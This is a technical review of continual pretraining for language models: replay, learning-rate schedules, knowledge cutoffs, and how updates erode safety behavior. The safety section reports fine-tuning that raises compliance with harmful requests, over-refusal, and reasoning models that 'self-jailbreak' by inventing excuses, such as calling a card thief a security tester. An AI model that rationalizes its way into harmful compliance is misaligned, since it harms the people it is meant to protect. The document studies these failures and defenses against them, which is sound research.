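The researchers then re-warmed the model while training on more of the Pile. The Pile loss still rose and had not recovered after 50 billion tokens. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a similar model. Re-warming to the original peak raised the Pile loss by up to 0.1 when the new data was more of the Pile, and by up to 0.35 when it was SlimPajama. The learning rate alone could therefore explain a little under a third of the initial rise with SlimPajama. At twice the original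 peak, the rises were 0.2 and 0.45.

Smaller updates need a lower peak learning rate. In experiments with monthly updates of a few billion tokens, described below, the best fixed peak was a thirtieth of the original one. Chen, Parker and colleagues chose the peak for their professional-text model by doing short pilot runs at each model size and picking the rate with the lowest stable training loss. A developer who copies this method should therefore also test the model's old abilities. After the warmup, they lowered the rate in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, then linearly over the last 20% of training.

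### Replay compared with full retraining

Ibrahim and colleagues combined re-warming and re-decaying with replay. They started from models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and tested two updates: 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a weak shift in the data, and 200 billion tokens of German web text, a strong one. Each replayed token replaced a new one, so replay did not lengthen training. The table shows the final losses for models with 405 million weights. Before the update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

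| Training | Pile loss, SlimPajama update | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss, German update | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% replay | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining on all data | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replaying 1% old data removed two thirds of the forgetting from the SlimPajama update but only about half of the much larger forgetting from the German one. The researchers settled on 5% replay for SlimPajama, the weaker shift, and 25% for German, the stronger one. With 25% replay, the loss was 2.33 on the Pile and 1.16 on German, and the average of the two matched that of full retraining.

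Retraining from scratch took 600 billion tokens for the Pile and SlimPajama together and 500 billion for the Pile and German text. Continuing from an existing model took 300 billion and 200 billion tokens, which is 50% and 60% fewer. The lower figures exclude the training of the existing model, which a developer with a model in use has already done.

The result for SlimPajama also held in a model with about 10 billion weights. With 5% replay, its average loss on the two collections was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for retraining, and its average benchmark accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 48.0%. On MMLU, however, the updated model scored 28.8%, not far above guessing, while the retrained one scored 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that limited training data caused this gap. They cite a later project that used 60% replay over 50 billion tokens and improved on MMLU.

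These experiments involved one update and one random seed. The researchers also tried training a model on SlimPajama one domain at a time, for example on all the books and then all the code. The results were poor, so it is better to shuffle new text from different sources together.

### Starting before the final decay

A developer who plans to update a model can avoid much of the re-warming by keeping a checkpoint from before the final decay. Ibrahim and colleagues call schedules that allow this infinite learning rate schedules. The learning rate rises once, then falls to a moderate constant value. For each release, the developer puts a copy of the model through a short decay and keeps the undecayed version for the next update. In a test on three 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama, this performed about as well as repeated cosine schedules. All three portions came from the same source,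 so the test provides little evidence about forgetting when the data changes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Rate Path Switching Training Paradigm for Version Updates*, isolated the effect of learning rate decay. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights for 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate by different amounts, and then updated each for another 10,000 steps with a full decay. Models whose learning rate fell less in the first stage were worse before the update but better after it.

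Path switching keeps a main path at the maximum learning rate and branches off a version with a decaying rate for each release. If each update adds one unit of data, retraining four successive versions from scratch takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of training. Ordinary continued pretraining takes 4, and path switching takes 5.8 because each of the first three versions needs an extra 0.6 units for its decaying branch. With a cosine schedule, the fourth version had a perplexity of 18.36 after retraining, 18.87 after ordinary continued pretraining and 18.09 with path switching. With two other schedules, the perplexity from path switching was within 0.1 of that from retraining. All four batches of data were random samples of one collection, so this experiment too tested efficient learning more than retention.

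Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from starting at earlier checkpoints, which seems to contradict these results. But their earlier checkpoints had also been trained on less text, so the learning rate was not the only difference. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept the amount of text equal.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, separate the effects of the learning rate and the new data with a formula. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, they fitted the loss during an update as

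loss = loss expected from continuing on the old data + B (1 − (1 + ES)^−β)

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of the update so far. The constants B, E and β depend on the data, and B is positive for the loss on old text. The second term starts at zero and approaches B as training continues. If β is 0.5, the term reaches half of B when ES is 3, and three quarters of B when ES is 15. Later training therefore raises the loss on old text less than the same amount of early training does, and a lower learning rate slows this increase.

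The second term was the same for every starting checkpoint. Undecayed checkpoints still reached a lower loss on new text because they had more left to gain from decay during the update. The formula also implies that a thoroughly trained model updated on very different text will not return to its original loss on the old data, however long the update runs.

Most open models are released only as final checkpoints, after the learning rate has decayed, and Wang, Tissue and colleagues urge developers to release an undecayed version too. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek continued training its own undecayed checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its programming ability. The resulting model kept most of its ability in ordinary language. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues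 that undecayed checkpoints are also better starting points for fine-tuning.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

A model in use for years needs many updates, and small losses can accumulate. In *TiC-LM*, a project at Apple, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 114 collections of web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on each of the other 113 collections in order. Complete runs used either 220 or 440 billion tokens.

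The researchers compared several ways to limit forgetting. One lowers the peak learning rate from each update to the next. Another fills half of each update with text from earlier months, and a more extreme version gives every month seen so far an equal share. They also tried elastic weight consolidation and a penalty on changes in the model's predictions. The alternative was to retrain from scratch about every two years, which produced seven models.

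The table shows each method's loss compared with a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. All the continued runs used 440 billion tokens.

| Method | Web text from earlier months | Web text from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Falling peak rate | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
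| Half replay, falling peak rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Replay prevented far more forgetting than the other methods. But when every month got an equal share of the update, too little of it was new text. By the hundredth month, only 1% of the update would come from that month. A model updated with half replayed text and a falling peak learning rate did as well on old web text as a retrained model. It did better on current text, partly because a retrained model could be up to two years old when tested.

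The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continued run. Continued training saves tokens only if someone wants a series of models. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, so someone who needed a single model in July 2024 would have used half as many tokens by training it from scratch as by running all the monthly updates.

Old web text was more useful for some subjects than for others. The next table compares losses on specialist text from the same date as the model's latest update.

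| Text | No replay | Half replay | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

A developer could replay more old text on stable subjects and less on fast-changing ones, though Li, Armandpour and colleagues leave adapting the share of replayed text to future work. Mathematics changes slowly, and NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is old enough that early web pages cover it well. Programming advice goes out of date quickly. Replaying text from before 2016 also takes up space without teaching the model anything about PyTorch, a library for training neural networks that came out that year.

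### Updating recent open models

Öncel and colleagues updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on educational web pages from crawls made after each model's cutoff. They added no separate replay, but only about 30% to 40% of the addresses in each crawl were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, so much of the "new" text served as replay.

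They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. On events after the old cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five of the six models improved. Each model's average accuracy on thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 0.06, for an OLMo 2 model on common-sense questions.

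Not all of the improvement came from learning new facts. The researchers also wrote questions about pages published after the last training crawl, which the models could not have seen. Scores on these questions rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the main gain. The updated models may have got better at guessing from recent trends or at answering this kind of question. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of new knowledge. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose by 6.4 points on events after the cutoff and fell by 2.6 on earlier ones.

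The averages also hide many changed answers. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo2-7B gained 26.0% of the answers and lost 9.3%. Across 191 combinations of models and settings, the models lost about 0.6 answers for each additional answer gained. Guessing accounts for some of these changes, particularly with only two options, but the same pattern appeared at every learning rate.

The choice of text mattered more than its quantity. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion for two of the three models compared, and seven passes through the smaller set did no better than one. For the two models examined, scores leveled off within the first third of training. In a learning-rate search on Gemma-3-1B, recall of news peaked at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁴. General benchmark scores were still improving at the higher rate,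 so using them alone to choose the rate would have led to a poor choice.

Low-rank adapters also worked for updates of this size. On Llama-3.2-3B, full training raised the score on new events from 0.484 to 0.540, and a rank-256 adapter reached 0.534.

### Facts that change and facts that stay

An update should change a model's answer to "Who is the prime minister?" but not to "Who was the prime minister in 2020?" An ordinary retention test would count the change as forgetting. A test of an updated model therefore needs separate questions for changed, unchanged and new facts.

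Lasting facts are easier to keep because new text keeps mentioning them. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tested models on names in Wikipedia passages that had not changed between versions. Models trained without replay did almost as well as models trained with it, and scores often peaked years after the model had seen the matching crawl. Facts that new text no longer mentions depend more on replay.

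Replay can do harm when facts have changed, because an old page may present an outdated fact as current. Dates in the training text can help the model tell the versions apart. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an assistant model with 9 billion weights, on dated records about people. Older records appeared in random order, while each person's recent records appeared in order of date. When a question gave no date, the model's accuracy on the current fact rose from 42% to 98%. The trained model also learned later replacements in fewer steps than the original model. A model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many steps as the one trained in date order. Web pages are much less tidy than these records, so the benefit for a general update may be smaller.

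A model that has read a new fact in only one sentence may repeat that sentence but fail to answer a question about it. Training on several rewordings helps the model recall the fact when a question is worded differently. *PASTA* (2026) applied this to news articles, combining paraphrases with training on the model's own outputs, and raised accuracy on questions about unknown facts from 0.02 to 0.82. Instead of only paraphrasing, synthetic continued pretraining (2024) uses a language model to pick out the people, places and ideas in a small set of documents and write many new passages about how they relate, which become the training text. The number of versions a fact needs depends on the model and the fact, so developers can keep adding versions until accuracy on unseen phrasings stops rising.

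Teaching a model new facts through question-and-answer examples may also teach it to make up answers to other questions, because the examples train it to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and became more likely to give false answers to other questions as they learned them. This is a reason to introduce new facts during continued pretraining and to build the later question-and-answer examples around what the updated model already knows.

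### Renewed post-training

Öncel and colleagues tested whether new knowledge survives post-training by giving the original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B identical SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The gains on recent events survived SFT in both models. DPO then increased the gain in OLMo2-7B but slightly reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B, so the news questions should be rerun after every stage.

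The developer can replace some of this work by adding the weight difference between the old assistant and its base to the updated base, or by distilling from the old assistant. Distillation prompts should avoid facts that have changed, because the new model would learn the old assistant's outdated answers. The developer also has to correct any post-training examples that mention the old cutoff.

Some abilities may need separate repair. When Chen, Parker and colleagues continued pretraining a model, it lost some of its ability to handle long documents. A dedicated stage of long-document training restored that ability, but they left that stage out of the final recipe because weight averaging, then DPO on long documents and reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, were largely enough.

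### Checking the new cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff reveals little about which facts it has learned, since the date may have come from a single post-training example. A better test is to group questions by the month of the event and find where accuracy falls. The questions should include events from after the new cutoff, as in the experiment by Öncel and colleagues, to show how well a model can score without having learned the facts. A third test is to use undated questions about things that have changed, because a model can learn a recent fact and still give the older one by default.

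A model's accuracy often starts to fall for events dated before the cutoff its developer states. *Dated Data*, a 2024 study cited by Öncel and colleagues, found this gap in many released models. Recent crawls contain a lot of old text, and people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff.

### What developers disclose

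Developers usually publish a new cutoff without explaining how they moved it. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a partial exception, because DeepSeek described the training but gave no new cutoff. It announced in 2025 that it had continued pretraining its V3 base model on 840 billion tokens so that the model could handle longer documents. It used 630 billion tokens, ten times as many as for the original V3, in a phase with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and 209 billion in a phase with inputs of up to 128,000. The added documents may also have brought the model's knowledge forward, but that is an inference.

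In a note dated January 29, 2025, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI updates GPT-4o and introduces Think button for advanced reasoning*, OpenAI said it had extended GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. Since the model kept its name, OpenAI most likely continued training the existing weights, though the name does not prove it.

For newer models, the published dates leave more doubt about how the developer moved the cutoff. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, gives that model's cutoff as August 31, 2025, eleven months later than for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Either continued pretraining or training a new model from scratch could produce such a jump, and models with the same cutoff may have different base models. Outsiders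 can compare how well two models recall events from each month, and similar patterns may suggest a shared base model. But post-training also changes how often a model guesses, so these comparisons can't establish how a developer moved the cutoff.

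## Keeping safety behavior through an update

A finished assistant refuses dangerous requests, admits when it does not know something, and keeps doing both when a user pushes back. It learned most of this in post-training, so an update can weaken it like any other ability, even if the new data is harmless. (This is different from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.)

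### Measures and their weaknesses

The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Papers often call this the attack success rate, even if the test consists of plain requests. Another model normally judges the answers, and the threshold for harm varies between papers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as harmful only if it receives the worst score on a five-point scale, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) counts the worst three scores. Changes within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers. The 2026 paper's judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample, compared with about 59% expected by chance.

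A model that refuses everything would have a perfect compliance score, so evaluators also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. They can do this using prompts that only sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" Honesty tests often ask questions the model can't answer and count how often it says it doesn't know. These questions need updating along with the model, because it should no longer say this about facts it has just learned. Tests of resistance to manipulation disguise a harmful request or press it over several turns.

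Results also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on general instruction data with five random seeds and gave each 440 harmful requests. After four epochs on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers, one Llama model complied with 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another. Results from repeated tests of the same model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model scolded the user for a racist request on one run and wrote the requested insults on another. If a remedy appears to lower compliance by five points in a single run, the difference may therefore be random variation.

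### Losses from supervised fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Training on the Dolly dataset did slightly less damage. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

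Newer open models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on Alpaca for five epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, compliance | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
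| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

The runs that trained all the weights used a high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to chance, so the model had lost much more than its safety training. The last row is more worrying for someone planning a normal update. Llama lost only about three points on MMLU, but its compliance with harmful requests rose by almost 39 points, which a test of general knowledge would not have shown.

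Gentler training does less harm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the same two models on 3,000 random Dolly examples for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama. Guo, Chen and colleagues had measured 73.6% and 66.9% after training on 100 Dolly examples with harsher settings. The two groups used different test requests, which may account for part of the gap.

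A developer who uses a company's fine-tuning service may instead find that the model complies with fewer harmful requests after training. This happened when Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service.

Medicine is the best-studied specialist subject. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) presses models over three-turn conversations in Japanese. Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85, so the larger model lost more. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically tuned version on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's demographic group. The tuned model made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs and the original in 6, a difference that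 could be due to chance. Specialist training does not always reduce safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less honest. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that, after full fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset, tended to invent answers instead of responding that it didn't know. Simple classifiers could still identify questions outside the model's knowledge from its internal states. The invented answers fit the earlier concern about teaching facts through question-and-answer examples.

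### Reasoning training and reinforcement learning

The largest losses come from training models to reason at length. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 313 harmful requests. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while the versions trained to reason complied with 60% to 95%. The training data covered subjects such as mathematics and code, and one series was trained on only about 1,000 examples.

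When asked directly, the reasoning models still labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. But many generated justifications for helping, for example that someone who wanted to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so it does not explain the rest.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards seems much safer than SFT. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of harmful requests to test Qwen2.5 models before and after training. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after SFT.

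The average makes reinforcement learning look somewhat better than it is. Much of the improvement came from a mathematics model that, before reinforcement learning, gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest set. The other four reinforcement-learning models got slightly worse on that set. The 32-billion-weight model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is more than chance would explain. Two SFT models with the same starting point reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so reinforcement learning still has a large advantage, though other groups had trained those SFT models on different data.

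Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, then

new probability of an approach ∝ old probability × e^(chance of success / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model uses a cautious approach half the time and an eager one half the time, and these are safe 90% and 30% of the time. Overall safety is 60%. If both approaches succeed equally often, training leaves the mix alone and safety stays at 60%. If success gives the eager approach twice the weight of the cautious one, the shares become one third and two thirds, and safety falls to 50%. The formula treats each request separately, though. Mathematics training contains no harmful requests, so any change in how the model handles them comes through the shared weights, which the argument leaves out.

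Yong and Bach's results seem to contradict this, because two of their unsafe model families had only reinforcement learning. One is UniReason, which Huan and colleagues trained from a base model, not a finished assistant, so it may never have had much safety training to lose. I would still run safety tests after reinforcement learning.

### Continued pretraining and repeated updates

Direct measurements of how continued pretraining affects a finished assistant's safety are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests a serious risk. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a model that had learned to reflect on safety only in post-training quickly lost the habit during further fine-tuning, while a model that had also learned it during pretraining kept it longer. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar contrast after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The question doesn't arise when a developer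 continues pretraining from the base model, because the updated model needs new safety training anyway.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured the loss of safety behavior over a series of updates. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with low-rank adapters on medicine, then law, then code, using 5,000 examples for each. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while the MMLU score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Mistral-7B-Instruct's combined score fell from 88.7 to 39.2. These scores call for some caution, because a starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74% on the truthfulness test even if the other two parts were perfect, which is surprisingly high for Llama 2. Bach and colleagues saw a smaller loss in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, which complied with 16.6% of harmful requests after four tasks in sequence.

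### Why refusal is fragile

One proposed cause is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to begin with an apology, and a refusal follows. Harmless training answers rarely begin with an apology, so fine-tuning on them makes this opening less likely. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the idea by forcing damaged Llama models to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Compliance with harmful requests fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the damage, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256. The opening therefore has a large effect but does not always prevent compliance. The explanation also fits reasoning models poorly, since they often recognize the harm first and change course later.

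Another proposal is that refusal depends on a small set of weights or directions, which an update can easily disturb. Guo, Chen and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss on refusals and found it concentrated in fewer directions than that for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sharpest curvature in one matrix of the last layer had grown 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. Signals for refusal still built up inside the damaged model, but signals for compliance grew stronger.

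Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model calculates its next token directly from that output, so almost any difference between the two models would show up there. *RefusalGuard* (2026) provides a better test. During training on school mathematics, it protects the directions involved in refusal, and the model stays much safer than with ordinary LoRA.

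Safety depends on a few directions in a model's weights, but that does not explain why harmless training damages it so reliably. As *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) points out, random changes to billions of weights would mostly miss those directions, yet refusals can drop sharply within five training steps. Work by Guo, Chen and colleagues suggests that examples whose gradients oppose safety make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. When they trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, compliance with harmful requests still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Under a second way of ranking examples, one of the three models tested did worse with the low-conflict set than with the random one.

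A shift in the form of the answers explains more of the damage. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less harm, so the damage came mainly from the unfamiliar answers, not from the training procedure. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients, which did the most damage, were often tasks with terse answers, such as classification, where the assistant would normally write more. In earlier work, He and colleagues instead blamed lists and mathematical formats, so no single format seems to be responsible. The common factor may be how much the answers differ from the model's own way of answering, which would also help explain why reinforcement learning does less damage.

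Bach and colleagues favor a related idea called elasticity, in which fine-tuning lets a model return toward its pretrained behavior. Models trained on the large-gradient examples did end up closer to the pretrained model's output probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.14 for Qwen, compared with 0.18 for medium-gradient examples. But they had also moved further from the assistant overall, so this doesn't establish a specific pull toward pretrained behavior.

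### Mixing in safety examples

Replaying safety data is the simplest remedy, but the examples have to suit the update. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered that rate to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, so most of the damage remained, and using more than 250 hardly helped.

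Yong and Bach did much better by adding 50 safety examples to 1,000 reasoning problems. The model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. The examples reasoned about a safety policy before refusing. This matched the format of the other training data, which may explain the better result. In about 37% of its safe answers, the model still produced excuses for helping but no longer went on to help.

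### Safety as a continual-learning problem

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the first task and the user's data as the second, then applies standard protections against forgetting. The researchers safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters on mathematics or code. The table shows the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests and its score on the new task, both in percent.

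| Method | Compliance after mathematics | Mathematics | Compliance after code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

DER (dark experience replay) stores harmful requests along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible token, and penalizes changes in those scores, much like the KL replay loss described earlier. The stored set was only 5% as large as the new dataset, or 250 examples for mathematics. A-GEM computes the gradient on stored refusals and, if the gradient on the new data conflicts with it, subtracts the conflicting part. In the earlier two-weight example, this would turn (−0.5, 1) into (0, 1). Learning without Forgetting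 needs no safety data. It keeps the model's final internal states on the new examples close to their values before the update.

The first two methods removed almost all the damage and lowered scores on the new task by at most three points, but the weight penalty did poorly. On code, DER's drop was about three problems out of 164.

DER reduces helpfulness more than these scores suggest. Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in a version of the experiment where a tenth of the training data was harmful. After mathematics training, DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary SFT. DER's store contained only harmful requests, so the model had no stored examples of answering harmless ones. An obvious next step is to add harmless look-alikes to the store. The original safety training was a single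 round of SFT, and a commercial assistant with several stages of safety training might respond differently.

### Constrained updates and merging

*SafeAnchor* combines three protections. It removes the part of each gradient that lies along directions important for safety, penalizes changes in predictions on 500 safety examples, and runs a short repair if refusals fall by more than 5% after an update. After the three updates to Llama 2, it scored 85.2 on safety and averaged 61.4 on the new subjects. Plain LoRA scored 43.6 on safety and 62.7 on the new subjects, and LoRA with 10% safety examples scored 64.8 and 60.9. O-LoRA, which separates the new adapters from one another but not from the original safety training, scored 48.7 on safety. Removing part of each gradient made each training step about 18% slower.

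Filtering the new data is easier to set up. Bach and colleagues train on only the fifth of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. Over four tasks, this lowered Qwen3-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 16.6% to 6.0%. Choosing a fifth at random lowered it to 11.8%, so almost half of the benefit came from training on less data. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients lowered compliance to 3.0% but also lowered scores on the new tasks by another 1.8 points.

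There is less evidence that merging protects safety. For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the changes made by safety training and by the new task. The merged model still complied with 16.0% of harmful requests after training on mathematics, and it lost six points on code. Simply averaging the weights with those of the original assistant may work better.

### Repeating safety training last

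Safety behavior is unusually easy to restore. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring compliance back to 0% after an update with 100 examples, and 50 safety examples after an update with 5,000. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, 60 training steps restored much of the lost honesty. This quick recovery resembles the spurious forgetting described earlier.

The repair can have side effects. General scores mostly held steady or rose, but one fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions. A model that refuses too much would also have a compliance rate of 0%, so over-refusal needs testing before and after the repair.

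A later update can undo a safety repair. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 extra safety examples, which brought its compliance with harmful requests to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. Heavy safety training beforehand therefore doesn't replace protection during the update. I would start with a low learning rate and about 5% safety examples in the format of the new data, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. If refusals still fall, a round of safety training at the end is short enough to repeat after every update.

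## Preventing regressions across the stages of post-training

Safety training is one of several stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Each stage updates the model, so it can undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, a fairly simple pipeline from 2024. It starts with SFT on about a million examples, then trains on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with RL on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Newer pipelines add stages for tool use, following exact instructions, long documents and software engineering.

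The abilities a model loses depend on the stage of post-training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that RL on checkable problems often shortened their model's reasoning, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. Training on human preferences could weaken instruction following, since an answer that people like may still break a word limit.

### Pretraining text and repeated rounds

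OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They responded by mixing pretraining text into the RL stage, which then maximized

average of [reward − β log (π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*))] + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

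The β term penalizes answers that have become much more likely than they were after SFT. The γ term replays the original data with ordinary next-token loss, which OpenAI could do because it had that data. Replay removed much, but not all, of the regression. Raising β alone lowered the reward and did not fix the regression.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in 2024 over six rounds, each with new data, SFT and DPO. Each round covered the whole range of skills again, so it also worked as replay. At each stage, Meta averaged models from runs with different data or settings. During DPO, it also used a next-token loss on the preferred answers, because DPO can otherwise make them less likely.

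### Qwen3's scores after each stage

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare stage-by-stage record of post-training. Alibaba first used SFT to teach long written reasoning, then improved it with RL on 3,995 problems. A second round of SFT added a mode that answers without reasoning, and the last stage was general RL on more than 20 kinds of task. The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores in reasoning mode.

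| Test | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

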